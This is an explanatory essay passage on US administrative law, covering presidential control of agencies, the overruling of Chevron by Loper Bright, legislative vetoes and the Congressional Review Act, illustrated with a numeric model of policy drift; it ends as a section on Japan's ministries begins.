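Civil service laws separately protect most career officials, and Trump has also tried to reduce that protection. In 2020 he created a category called Schedule F for career officials who influence policy, so that agencies could dismiss them more easily. President Biden abolished it in 2021. Trump revived it by executive order in January 2025 and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in the category must carry out the administration's policies faithfully, but the order doesn't require them to support the president personally.

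The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service, estimated in 2025 that the change would affect about 50,000 posts and published the final rule in February 2026. Posts move into the category only when the president orders it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court majority, cited in a separate opinion a 2026 rule covering "tens of thousands" of posts, evidently this one, as another way for presidents to gain control over agencies.

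Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning could end civil service protection altogether, since many career officials also exercise some executive power. The majority didn't address this. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials become experts partly because their jobs are secure, so making them easier to dismiss could reduce the government's expertise as well as officials' resistance to the president.

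### What happens to the old bargains?

Suppose that without the pollution agency, policy would have stayed at 35, a loss of 225 to the coalition. The coalition creates an insulated agency at 60 because that cuts its loss to 100. If a court then removes the insulation and each side governs half the time, the coalition's average loss rises to 450, more than the 225 it would have lost with no agency. But if policy would otherwise have stayed at 20, a loss of 900, the coalition would want the agency even without insulation. The ruling's effect on a bargain therefore depends partly on how badly Congress wanted the agency.

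Sotomayor presented evidence that Congress cared a great deal about agency independence. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to protect its members from dismissal. She also quoted a 1941 history's finding that nobody had proposed a trade commission without independence.

Gorsuch agreed that Congress might have delegated less power if it had expected presidents to control it, but he noted that Congress had also given broad powers to agencies whose heads presidents could always dismiss. Congress was willing to create at least one powerful commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission, without a legal guarantee of its independence. It did so in 1934, when *Myers* seemed to rule out limits on dismissal, and the law contains none.

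Congress will find it hard to take these powers back. It delegated them by simple majorities, but a president who now controls them will probably veto a bill to reclaim them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect" and wants the courts to respond by limiting how much power Congress can delegate.

The majority's best argument, in terms of drift, is that an insulated agency at 60 also departs from the law, and voters have no direct way to correct it. A president who wants 80 can now move a commission towards 80 without persuading Congress to change the law, even though the coalition agreed on 50. The voters who elected that president may well want 80 too. The ruling therefore makes agencies more accountable to current voters through the president, but not necessarily more faithful to the laws they carry out.

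Congress still has some ways to limit presidents' control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could abolish or divide agencies. It also suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority, before it acts. The Senate could then stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members.

These rules would work better against a president who wants a commission to do more than against one who wants it to do less. The National Labor Relations Board already needed three members to decide cases, so when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, leaving two, it could not decide any.

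## Do courts keep agencies within the law?

Presidents now have more control over commissions such as the FTC, but every agency still has to stay within its statute. A person or company harmed by a rule can usually ask a federal court whether the law allows the rule. Judges can answer most easily when Congress has been precise, as it was about selling "mature" trees from the national forests. Many statutes use words with several reasonable meanings, and a court then has to choose between its own reading and the agency's. Lawyers call it deference when the court accepts the agency's reasonable reading over its own.

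### Chevron and the bubble

In 1977 Congress told states with unhealthy air to require permits, with strict conditions, for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. It didn't make clear whether a "source" was a whole factory or each large piece of equipment inside it. Suppose a steelworks adds a furnace that emits 150 tons of a pollutant a year, but cuts its emissions elsewhere on the site by the same amount. It needs a permit if the furnace is a source, but not if the source is the whole steelworks, because total emissions haven't risen.

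In August 1980, under President Carter, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted both the plant and its components as sources. In October 1981, after the Reagan administration had begun a review of regulatory burdens, the agency reversed itself and let states use the bubble. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the new rule. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted this programme to improve the air, and that the bubble suited only programmes meant to keep air from getting worse.

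The Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984) reversed that decision by six votes to none. Justice John Paul Stevens set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, the court enforces Congress's answer. If it hasn't, the court accepts any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently. Stevens found no answer about bubbles in the statute or the debates over it. He also found the EPA's reading reasonable, since requiring a permit for every new machine could discourage companies from replacing old, dirty ones.

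Stevens gave several reasons for deferring to the EPA. The subject was technical, the agency had explained itself in detail, and the choice required balancing clean air against economic growth. Judges aren't experts on pollution and have no constituency, while agencies work under a president whom voters can replace. An agency could therefore rely on a new administration's views of wise policy, within the limits of what Congress had delegated.

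Stevens also wrote that Congress might have left the gap because it wanted the EPA to decide, because it never thought about the question, or because it couldn't agree and each side took its chances with the agency. He thought the reason made no difference to a court, but it does affect whether the EPA drifted. If Congress couldn't agree, the coalition of 1977 had no policy on bubbles for the agency to depart from.

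Reed (1984), in *Three Strikes and the Umpire Is Out*, described Chevron as a rebuke to appeals judges for inserting their own policy preferences. At the time, deference helped a Republican administration relax a rule. Anne Gorsuch headed the EPA when it issued the relaxed version in 1981, and her son Neil later became a leading critic of Chevron on the Supreme Court.

### Did deference let agencies widen their powers?

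In the earlier pollution example, suppose the words of the law could reasonably mean anything from 40 to 65, and a judge thinks 50 is the best reading. Under Chevron, an agency that wants 65 can choose it. If the next president prefers 40, the agency can switch to 40 without a new law. Officials also have a reason to search old statutes for vague wording whenever they want a power that Congress hasn't clearly given them.

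Critics objected most when courts deferred to an agency about the extent of its own authority, because the agency then helped decide how much power it had. After a Supreme Court decision in 2005, an agency could override a court's earlier reading of a law, unless that court had called the law unambiguous. Neil Gorsuch complained of regulatory "whiplash". His main example was internet service, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changed its reading of the same statute under Obama, under Trump and again under Biden.

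Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, examined how often agencies made such reversals. They found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld an agency's reading of a law at Chevron's second step. In each case the court had told the agency that the law was unclear, so the agency knew it could change its reading. Agencies later reversed only three of the rules, which concerned internet service, the financial reports of certain labour unions, and the standards that career-training programmes must meet for their students to get federal aid.

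This is good evidence that the internet dispute was unusual. But Bressman and Stack counted only changes to a wholly inconsistent reading of the law. They didn't count the wildlife service's decisions to take the gray wolf off the endangered list and later put it back, because they treated this as a new policy under the same reading. They also counted only changes made after the court ruled. In Chevron, the EPA changed its reading before the case reached court, so a case like it would count as a reversal only if the agency changed its reading again after the ruling. An agency that stretched its powers once and then kept to that reading would also appear stable.

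Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) found that agencies won 77.4 per cent of the time in the appeals courts when judges applied Chevron. They won 56 per cent of the time when judges applied the weaker standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades the judges. The gap suggests that deference helped agencies win. How much it helped is less certain, because judges had some choice of standard and may have turned to Chevron when they already found the agency's reading reasonable.

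### Major questions

The Supreme Court began withholding deference on the most important questions well before it overruled Chevron. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* traces the change to a 2000 decision that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority to regulate tobacco. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009. In January 2022 the justices blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly, although the workplace safety agency had broad power to protect workers from hazards. Later that year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, they held that the EPA could not make rules intended to shift electricity generation away from coal.

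Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency can make a decision of great economic or political importance. Justice Gorsuch defended the doctrine as a way to keep lawmaking with the people's elected representatives. The justices have not settled what makes a question major.

The doctrine makes it harder for an agency to find a large new power in an old statute, which is one form of drift. But a coalition can hardly speak clearly about a problem it hasn't foreseen. The Congress that passed the workplace safety law in 1970 wrote in broad terms, and nobody knows whether its members would have wanted the law to cover vaccination in a pandemic. Under the doctrine, courts resolve that doubt against the agency.

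### Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled Chevron in a case brought by fishing companies. The National Marine Fisheries Service required some boats to carry observers and wanted the companies to pay for them, though the statute didn't clearly say they had to. The Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay.

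Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The act requires judges to defer to agencies on policy and findings of fact, but not on questions of law. Roberts quoted an earlier description of the act as a check on administrators whose "zeal" might carry them further than Congress had contemplated. In his view, an unclear statute still has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, and judges have to find it. Many gaps are probably accidents of drafting, so a gap doesn't show that Congress wanted the agency to fill it. He wrote that courts have special competence in "resolving statutory ambiguities" and agencies do not.

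Agencies kept several advantages. Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading under *Skidmore*, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed, has held it consistently, or based it on facts within its expertise. Congress can also give an agency discretion. One labour law exempts certain home-care workers, with the terms of the exemption "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Words like "appropriate" or "reasonable" can have a similar effect. In those cases the best reading of the law is that the agency decides, and the court checks only that the agency stays within its limits and gives reasons. Past rulings that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* also remain binding, including the ruling on pollution "bubbles" in *Chevron* itself.

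Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that Congress generally expects agencies to settle what it leaves open, because it knows that its laws will have gaps and that experts are better placed to fill them. One of her examples was the question of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under a law on medicines. In reply to the argument from the 1946 act, she said that the act doesn't specify how much weight judges should give an agency's reading, and that courts had deferred to some agency readings in the 1940s. The majority, she wrote, "gives itself exclusive power over every open issue". She also warned of a "jolt to the legal system" as litigants reopened settled cases.

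Roberts and Kagan were both guessing at what Congress would have wanted. Roberts was probably right that many gaps are accidental, but an accidental gap is no more evidence that Congress wanted judges to fill it than that it wanted agencies to. For laws passed between 1984 and 2024, Kagan has another argument, because drafters who followed the courts knew that an unclear word would normally leave the choice to the agency.

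### How much Congress may delegate

Congress can satisfy both Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine by delegating clearly, but the nondelegation doctrine would stop it from delegating some decisions at all. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which in principle cannot hand it to anyone else, but the courts have required only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress must make the policy decision itself and may leave others to "fill up the details".

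In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the justices declined to tighten the test. A 1996 law tells the FCC to collect contributions from telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum, but asked that the money be "sufficient" for the purpose. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued that this gave the agency an unlimited power to tax. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Kagan wrote for the majority that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the FCC may not raise more than the programme needs, and that the law describes whom the programme should serve and what it should provide. Gorsuch dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito.

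A spending limit stated in words constrains the FCC less than one stated in dollars, because the FCC has much of the say over what the programme needs. But striking down the law in court would not have brought the agency closer to what the 1996 coalition intended, because the coalition had deliberately left the amount to the FCC.

### Win rates since 2024

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reviewed the first six months of decisions that cited *Loper Bright*. Lower federal courts blocked new rules or sent them back to agencies in 31 of 37 decisions, or 84 per cent. Agencies did much better with orders, such as permits and enforcement actions against particular companies. Courts fully upheld orders 54 times and rejected them at least partly 22 times. Across all civil cases, the government won 62.8 per cent.

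The figure for new rules overstates the effect of Loper Bright. Several of the 31 decisions were about the same rule, such as those on the Education Department's extension of its sex discrimination rules to gender identity. Craig, a law professor, thought courts would have struck down many of the rules anyway. New rules are also more likely than permits to use an old law in a new way.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) counted 91 cases in which lower courts seriously applied Loper Bright in the first 14 months after the ruling. It treated a case as a win for the agency if the court accepted the agency's reading of the law, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason. Goodwin and Holm wrote it for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger public protections and opposes the ruling.

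| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the law clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The court found that Congress had left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear law | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm suggest that an agency should try to persuade judges that a law is unclear or gives the agency discretion. That may be good advice, but the table is weak evidence for it. Judges may be more willing to say that Congress left the choice to an agency when they already agree with it, so the categories may partly reflect the result rather than explain it. Respect under *Skidmore* seems to have made little difference. Among the 49 cases in which the court chose the best reading, agencies won eight of the 15 in which judges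 considered *Skidmore* and 19 of the other 34.

Goodwin and Holm compare their 57 per cent with a rate of more than 70 per cent under Chevron. Ryan Mulvey argues in *De Novo Review Is Working* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026) that the fall shows Chevron had encouraged agencies to go beyond the law. His foundation favours limits on agencies, and he was apparently one of the fishing companies' lawyers, since the same name appears on their briefs. The rate could also have fallen if agencies had kept within the law and judges had begun to replace the agencies' reasonable readings of it with their own.

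Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department tax litigator, told a conference in January 2026 that agencies' win rates had held steady at around 60 per cent, Shaw reports in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami,' Legal Experts Say*. Her department defends agencies in court and has an interest in making their record look strong, and Shaw's report doesn't describe her data. Her figure is close to Goodwin and Holm's, so the disagreement is mostly about what the rate was before. Barnett and Walker's 77.4 per cent covers only decisions in which appeals judges applied Chevron, while the new counts include trial courts and cases that might never have qualified for deference. With only 91 cases, chance could easily move the rate by ten points either way.

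Even a perfect count of agency wins would be misleading, because the mix of cases changes. Suppose courts hear 20 challenges, ten strong and ten weak, and agencies win only the weak ones, a win rate of 50 per cent. If prisoners without lawyers then file 20 more weak petitions, agencies will win 30 cases out of 40, or 75 per cent, although no judge has become more lenient towards agencies. Craig found many such petitions among the early cases citing Loper Bright.

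Agencies also adjust to the ruling. If officials stop writing rules that depend on doubtful readings of statutes, they may win as often as they did under Chevron, even though the ruling has changed what they attempt. A Treasury lawyer at the same conference said his department now explains its legal authority at the start of a rule. The government also chooses which cases to defend. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, the Trump administration stopped defending several of its predecessor's health rules, so some of the disputes most likely to test the new standard never reached an appeals court.

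### Whose reading?

Loper Bright changes least where Congress gave a clear answer, because Chevron's first step already required judges to enforce it. Some judges probably stopped looking for a clear answer too soon, and stricter review should bring policy closer to the law in their cases. The First Step Act of 2018, for instance, lets federal prisoners earn time off by completing programmes. The Bureau of Prisons began counting credit towards this time off only when a prisoner reached his assigned prison. As Craig recounts, a judge in New Jersey applied Loper Bright and ruled that prisoners were eligible from the day they entered federal custody.

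When a law is unclear, courts may find little legislative intent to restore. In 2024 the FDA decided that its power over medical "devices" covered tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* suggests that a court might well have accepted this under Chevron, because Congress had defined "device" broadly. In 2025 a district judge held that the statute's plain language did not cover these tests. The judge's reading may have been better, but if Congress never considered such tests, he was choosing a policy as much as the FDA was.

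When courts don't defer to agencies, judges' own politics may affect which reading of a statute they choose. Barnett and Walker, with Christina Boyd, reported in 2018 that appeals judges divided less along partisan lines when they applied Chevron. If that is right, removing deference replaces some drift by agencies with drift by courts.

A court's mistake is also harder to undo. In the pollution example, the coalition agreed on 50 and the agency moved to 65. A judge who reads the law correctly will return policy to 50, but one who reads it as 70 will leave it further from the bargain than the agency did. The president, who likes 70 best, would veto a bill to correct the mistake. Under Chevron, a later agency could have moved back towards 50, but now it is bound by the judge's reading. But a fixed reading also protects the original bargain by stopping presidents from reinterpreting the law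 after each election. Loper Bright therefore probably does more to prevent coalitional drift through reinterpretation than to ensure that the first reading is right.

Courts can do much less when an agency departs from the law by failing to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Judges also have to wait for somebody to sue, as they did over the residence condition on irrigated farms.

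## How has Congress tried to cancel what agencies decide?

Congress can undo an agency's decision without waiting for a lawsuit by passing a new law, though in the pollution example one chamber or the president would often block it. For about fifty years, Congress therefore wrote many laws with a legislative veto, which let it cancel an agency's decision without the president's consent.

### The legislative veto

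In 1932 Congress gave President Hoover power to reorganise the executive branch, on condition that either chamber could block his plans within 60 days. This condition let Congress delegate a power it might otherwise have kept, without knowing in advance how the president would use it. Later laws applied the idea to arms sales, deportations and agencies' rules, including the FTC's from 1980. Some required both chambers to vote to block a decision, while others let one chamber or even a committee do so. The Supreme Court later quoted a count of 295 such provisions in 196 laws.

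Suppose that cancelling the pollution agency's rule restores the old policy of 20. The agency wants 65, the House 40 and the Senate 60. If either chamber can cancel the rule alone, the agency has to stop at 60, because the House prefers 20 to anything above 60. If both chambers have to agree to cancel it, the agency can set 65, which the Senate much prefers to 20. So a one-chamber veto reduces drift here, but it also lets one chamber undo the original bargain. If an election moves the House to 30, it will cancel a rule of 50 that carries out the law exactly, because it prefers 20.

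The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of hardship. The law let either chamber overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven of the nine justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White objected that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to the agencies.

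Two weeks later the justices struck down Congress's veto over FTC rules. Lawmakers had used it in 1982 to cancel a rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects. The FTC issued a new version in 1984 without that requirement, so the dealers largely got what they wanted anyway.

Since *Chadha*, Congress has had to pass a law to cancel an agency's act, and the president can veto that law. Some legislative vetoes survive in practice. Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, found that Congress had written more than 400 new ones by 2005, mostly for committees to use. Agencies have often complied, because the same committees control their money.

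Presidents are less cooperative. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 still lets the two chambers order troops withdrawn without the president's signature, but according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, administrations of both parties have argued this is unconstitutional. Senator Thom Tillis, who opposed such a measure on Iran after the November 2026 elections, called it "just a statement from Congress".

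### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

Congress recovered part of its lost power in 1996 with the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a rule by joint resolution. The president can sign or veto a joint resolution like any other bill, so the act complies with *Chadha*. Congress could also cancel a rule by ordinary law, according to Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers*. The act's advantage is avoiding the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate.

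Before a new rule takes effect, the agency has to send it to both chambers and to GAO, Congress's auditor. In *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, Hart-Curran (2026) explains that the act defines a rule broadly enough to include guidance and policy statements. It excludes decisions about a particular party and most of an agency's internal business.

Members then have 60 calendar days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution against the rule. After 20 days, 30 senators can petition to take the resolution away from a committee that hasn't acted on it. A simple majority can call up the resolution and pass it within 60 Senate session days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional* (2026). In *The Congressional Review Act* (2026), Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, says the Senate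 may debate it for at most ten hours. Members can cancel the whole rule but can't amend it.

If an agency submits a rule in the last 60 working days of a session in either chamber, the review periods start again early in the next session. This stops an administration from escaping review by waiting until Congress is about to adjourn. After an election, it also lets a new Congress review rules from a departing president's last few months. For the Biden administration, that period began on 16 August 2024.

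Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorises it. The act doesn't define the phrase, and no court interpreted it until August 2025. In 2017 Congress had cancelled a broad FCC rule on customers' privacy that included a section on data breaches. In 2024 the FCC issued a new rule on breaches alone. Hart-Curran recounts that a federal appeals court allowed it because the new rule, taken as a whole, differed from the old one. The court also found differences between the two sets of breach requirements. A dissenting judge would have compared only those requirements, and he thought the majority had shown agencies how to get round the act with minor changes.

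The ruling may not last, since the FCC has asked the court to pause the case while it reconsiders the rule. Under a broad ban, an agency that a law requires to act might have to find a different way to carry out that law or wait for Congress to authorise the old approach.

### Why it usually needs a new president

Presidents seldom want to cancel their own administration's rules. Obama vetoed five resolutions and Biden 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Trump vetoed one in 2020 that would have cancelled his own education department's rule on loan relief for students whose colleges had misled them. The Congressional Review Act is therefore most powerful just after a change of president, when the new president's party also controls both chambers, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) explains.

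| When the president signed | Rules cancelled | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017–18 | 16 | Obama (15), Trump (1) |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Biden |
| April 2026 | 1 | Biden |

Trump signed 22 Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025, more than the 20 that presidents had signed in all earlier years combined. By that December, he had signed 38 of the 42, according to figures in Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025).

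Congress has used the act to cancel only one rule issued under the president then in office, a 2017 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's director was an Obama appointee with legal protection against dismissal, so Trump had no reason to defend his rule. Congress can use the act against a sitting president's agencies when he has limited control over them, but such cases will probably become rarer now that presidents have wider power to dismiss agency heads.

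The resolution of April 2026 cancelled a January 2023 order that closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining leases for 20 years. On 3 December 2026 the Senate gave final approval to two more resolutions, which would cancel federal approval of California's pollution rules for ships in port and for harbour craft, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules for Ships* (2026). If Trump signs both, the total will reach at least 45. Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026) records a vote of 51 to 48 to take up the resolution on ships in port, with only two Republicans and no Democrats voting against their party.

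An administration can protect its rules by finishing them early. In *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jones and Revesz report that the Biden administration completed its most important environmental rules before August 2024, including those on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants. After that date it also issued more than 100 major rules that had no court-ordered deadline, and Congress cancelled only two of them. Revesz ran the White House office that managed this timing, so he is praising his own work, but the list of cancelled rules supports him, since it includes a rule on driving in one national park and none of the administration's best-known policies.

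Thirteen of the 22 cancellations in 2025 concerned rules that agencies had submitted in the usual way near the end of Biden's term. In five of those cases, advocacy groups had sued to make the agency act, and the resulting deadline fell in the period when the next Congress could cancel the rule. Canceling those five rules undid what the groups had won in court and limited the agencies' freedom to try again.

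### Old decisions that agencies never submitted

The other nine cancellations in 2025 concerned decisions that the Biden administration had never submitted to Congress because it didn't consider them rules. The 60-day review period doesn't start until an agency submits its decision. Members of Congress can ask GAO whether an unsubmitted decision was a rule. If GAO concludes that it was, Congress treats GAO's opinion as the submission, and the 60 days start however old the decision is. Republicans had used this method in Trump's first term to cancel the consumer bureau's 2013 guidance on car loans.

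In 2025 they used it against six decisions of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West. Four were resource management plans, which set out where in a region the bureau will allow uses such as mining, grazing and recreation. The other two governed oil and gas development in Alaska. The oldest of the six dated from April 2022. The Interior Department, which oversees the bureau, had never regarded the bureau's management plans as rules.

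GAO may well be right that land plans are rules, given the Congressional Review Act's broad definition. But under the act, a rule can't take effect until the agency submits it to Congress. Jones and Revesz warn that this puts in doubt every land plan since 1996 that agencies didn't submit, and possibly the oil and gas leases that depend on those plans. By treating the plans as rules, a party that wants more drilling could therefore have weakened the legal basis for some of it.

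The Interior Department also had not originally submitted the Minnesota mining order to Congress, which cancelled it more than three years after the department issued it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes this as another case in which Congress used a GAO opinion, but the American Action Forum's table of resolutions lists no such opinion. The Center advises agencies to start submitting guidance and land orders so that the 60 days run out while a friendly president is still in office.

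### California's vehicle waivers

The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California can ask the EPA for a waiver. The EPA must grant it unless it finds one of three faults listed in the Act, for example that California doesn't need the standards. Under Biden, the EPA approved three waivers, including one for a plan to require new cars to be zero-emission by 2035, with some plug-in hybrids allowed. It treated each waiver as a decision on one state's request, not as a rule.

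In February 2025 Trump's EPA sent the same waivers to Congress and called them rules. GAO repeated its earlier opinion that they were not, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed. The Republican majority passed the three resolutions anyway, and Trump signed them in June. California and ten other states sued the same day, and the case is still pending.

In June 2026 the EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more waivers, some up to 15 years old. A federal judge in Washington barred this effort on 2 September, Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it, but the judge found that the EPA had relabelled the waivers under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Mondaq, the order restrains only the EPA, so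 Congress can still vote on the resolutions.

Nobody doubts that Congress could have cancelled the waivers by an ordinary law. The dispute is over whether doing so required 51 votes in the Senate or 60. If Congress can call a decision on one applicant a rule, it can use the faster procedure to cancel all but a few agency decisions.

### Does cancelling these decisions enforce the law?

Cramer, who led the effort against the North Dakota land plan, thinks the act is Congress's best way to recover power it gave away. He argues that a 1976 law requires the bureau to manage federal land for multiple uses, and that the plan violated that law by restricting energy production too much. In his view, Congress was correcting bureaucratic drift. A resolution also lasts longer than an executive order because it limits what a later administration can replace the rule with.

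Cramer is probably right that agencies listen to a Congress that can cancel their work, but his evidence that the plan broke the law is weak. The definition of multiple use that he quotes allows "the use of some land for less than all of the resources", so a plan doesn't violate it merely by closing some land to coal. As it did in the Forest Service's 1960 act, Congress left the balance between uses largely to the agency.

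Opponents object that a resolution can only cancel a whole plan, so Congress can't use it to fix just the parts it dislikes. Frederico Holm, in The Regulatory Review's *Misusing the Congressional Review Act as a Tool for Land Management Policy*, reports that agencies held more than 100 public meetings on five of the cancelled plans. Congress undid that work with quick votes. Meetings don't prove that a plan was lawful or wise, but the objection is sound. If Congress thought a plan wrongly closed one coalfield, it could have reopened the coalfield by ordinary law and kept the rest of the plan.

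The California waivers are a harder case for the act's supporters. Congress created the exception for California in 1967, expanded it in 1977 and told the EPA to grant waivers unless it found a specified fault. If the EPA found none, the law required it to approve the waivers. Supporters can still say that today's voters elected a different Congress. That is an argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the EPA departed from it.

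### Spending riders and the REINS Act

Congress can stop an agency more selectively with a spending rider, which forbids the agency to spend money on a particular purpose. Riders also need the president's signature, but they can work against a sitting president because Congress attaches them to the laws that fund the government, and vetoing those laws risks a shutdown. During the 1990s, Republicans used riders to delay a workplace safety rule on repetitive strain injuries. Clinton's administration issued the rule in November 2000, and it became the first that Congress cancelled under the Congressional Review Act.

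Riders normally last only as long as the spending law, usually a year, so Congress has to keep renewing them. They also depend on enforcement. The Agriculture Department went ahead with reorganising the Forest Service despite the limits in a spending law, until a judge stopped it.

The proposed REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would go much further. A major rule, usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, could not take effect until both chambers approved it and the president signed. The House has passed versions of the bill several times since 2011, but none has become law.

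Under the REINS Act, either chamber could block a major rule by not approving it. In the pollution example, this would give each chamber the same power as the old one-chamber veto.

| Method | Who can stop the rule | Policy set by an agency that wants 65 | Does a rule at 50 survive if the House moves to 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-chamber veto | Either chamber | 60 | No |
| Two-chamber veto | Both chambers together | 65 | Yes |
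| Congressional Review Act | Both chambers and the president together | 65 | Yes |
| REINS Act | Either chamber or the president | 60 | No |

The REINS Act would make legislators take responsibility for expensive rules, which is an advantage if they delegate partly to avoid blame. But Congress often delegates because it lacks time and expertise, and it would need both to judge 100 major rules in a few months. Rules, including some that an earlier Congress had ordered, could fail because Congress didn't find time for them.

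### Correcting agencies or reversing presidents

Congress has mainly used the Congressional Review Act to reverse decisions made under a previous president. Of the 43 decisions it cancelled up to April 2026, 42 came from an earlier administration, and the other came from a director whom an earlier president had appointed. Which decisions Congress cancels depends mostly on when an agency issued a rule and who won the next election, rather than on how far the agency had strayed from the law.

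The act can even move policy away from the law. In 2022 Congress ordered a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas facilities, and the EPA wrote a rule to carry it out. A new Congress cancelled the rule in 2025, but its resolution left the instruction to collect the charge in place. In the pollution example, suppose both chambers and the president come to want 30. They will cancel a rule at 50, because the old policy of 20 is closer to what they want. Policy will then return to 20, which is 30 points from a law that nobody has repealed. This is coalitional drift, though Congress has at least voted for it openly.

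Some of the cancelled rules may well have departed from the law. The threat of cancellation might also make agencies more careful, which can't be seen by counting resolutions. But the clearest response so far has been the Biden administration's, which changed when agencies finished their rules, with little sign that it changed their content.

The next few years should show how far Congress can use the act against a sitting president. GovInfo's *Congressional Review Act* lists dozens of resolutions that members introduced in early 2026 against the Trump administration's own decisions, many of them withdrawals of consumer protection guidance. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. They will have enough votes to pass such resolutions, but overriding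 Trump's vetoes would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.

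## Did Japan's ministries govern its politicians, and how did that change?

Congress struggles to cancel an agency's decision because both chambers, and usually the president, have to agree. Japan's parliament, the Diet, had an easier task for most of the postwar period. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed continuously from 1955 to 1993 and could in principle have overruled any ministry, but it seldom did so openly. Scholars have long disagreed about whether the party couldn't control the ministries or had no reason to correct them.

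### The case that officials ruled

In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the best-known argument that officials ran Japan. He held that politicians reigned while officials ruled, and his main example was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). He called the United States a regulatory state, which set rules for competition and left the outcome to companies. He called Japan a developmental state, which decided what industries the country ought to have and helped them grow.

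Officials drafted nearly all legislation and controlled the national budget. According to Johnson, the Diet had amended the budget only once since 1955, making small cuts to defence spending in 1972. Curtis (2002) points out in *Politicians and Bureaucrats* that Diet members also had very little staff and few think tanks to consult. They therefore relied on the ministries for information.

MITI also had a lot of power over companies. Until 1964 it allocated the foreign currency they needed for imports. It also used "administrative guidance", which meant making requests without legal force, such as asking a company to delay building a new plant. Companies that complied got easier access to loans, tax breaks and permission to import technology. Companies could refuse. Johnson names Sony and Honda as firms that did well without strong government ties, but he thought there were few others.

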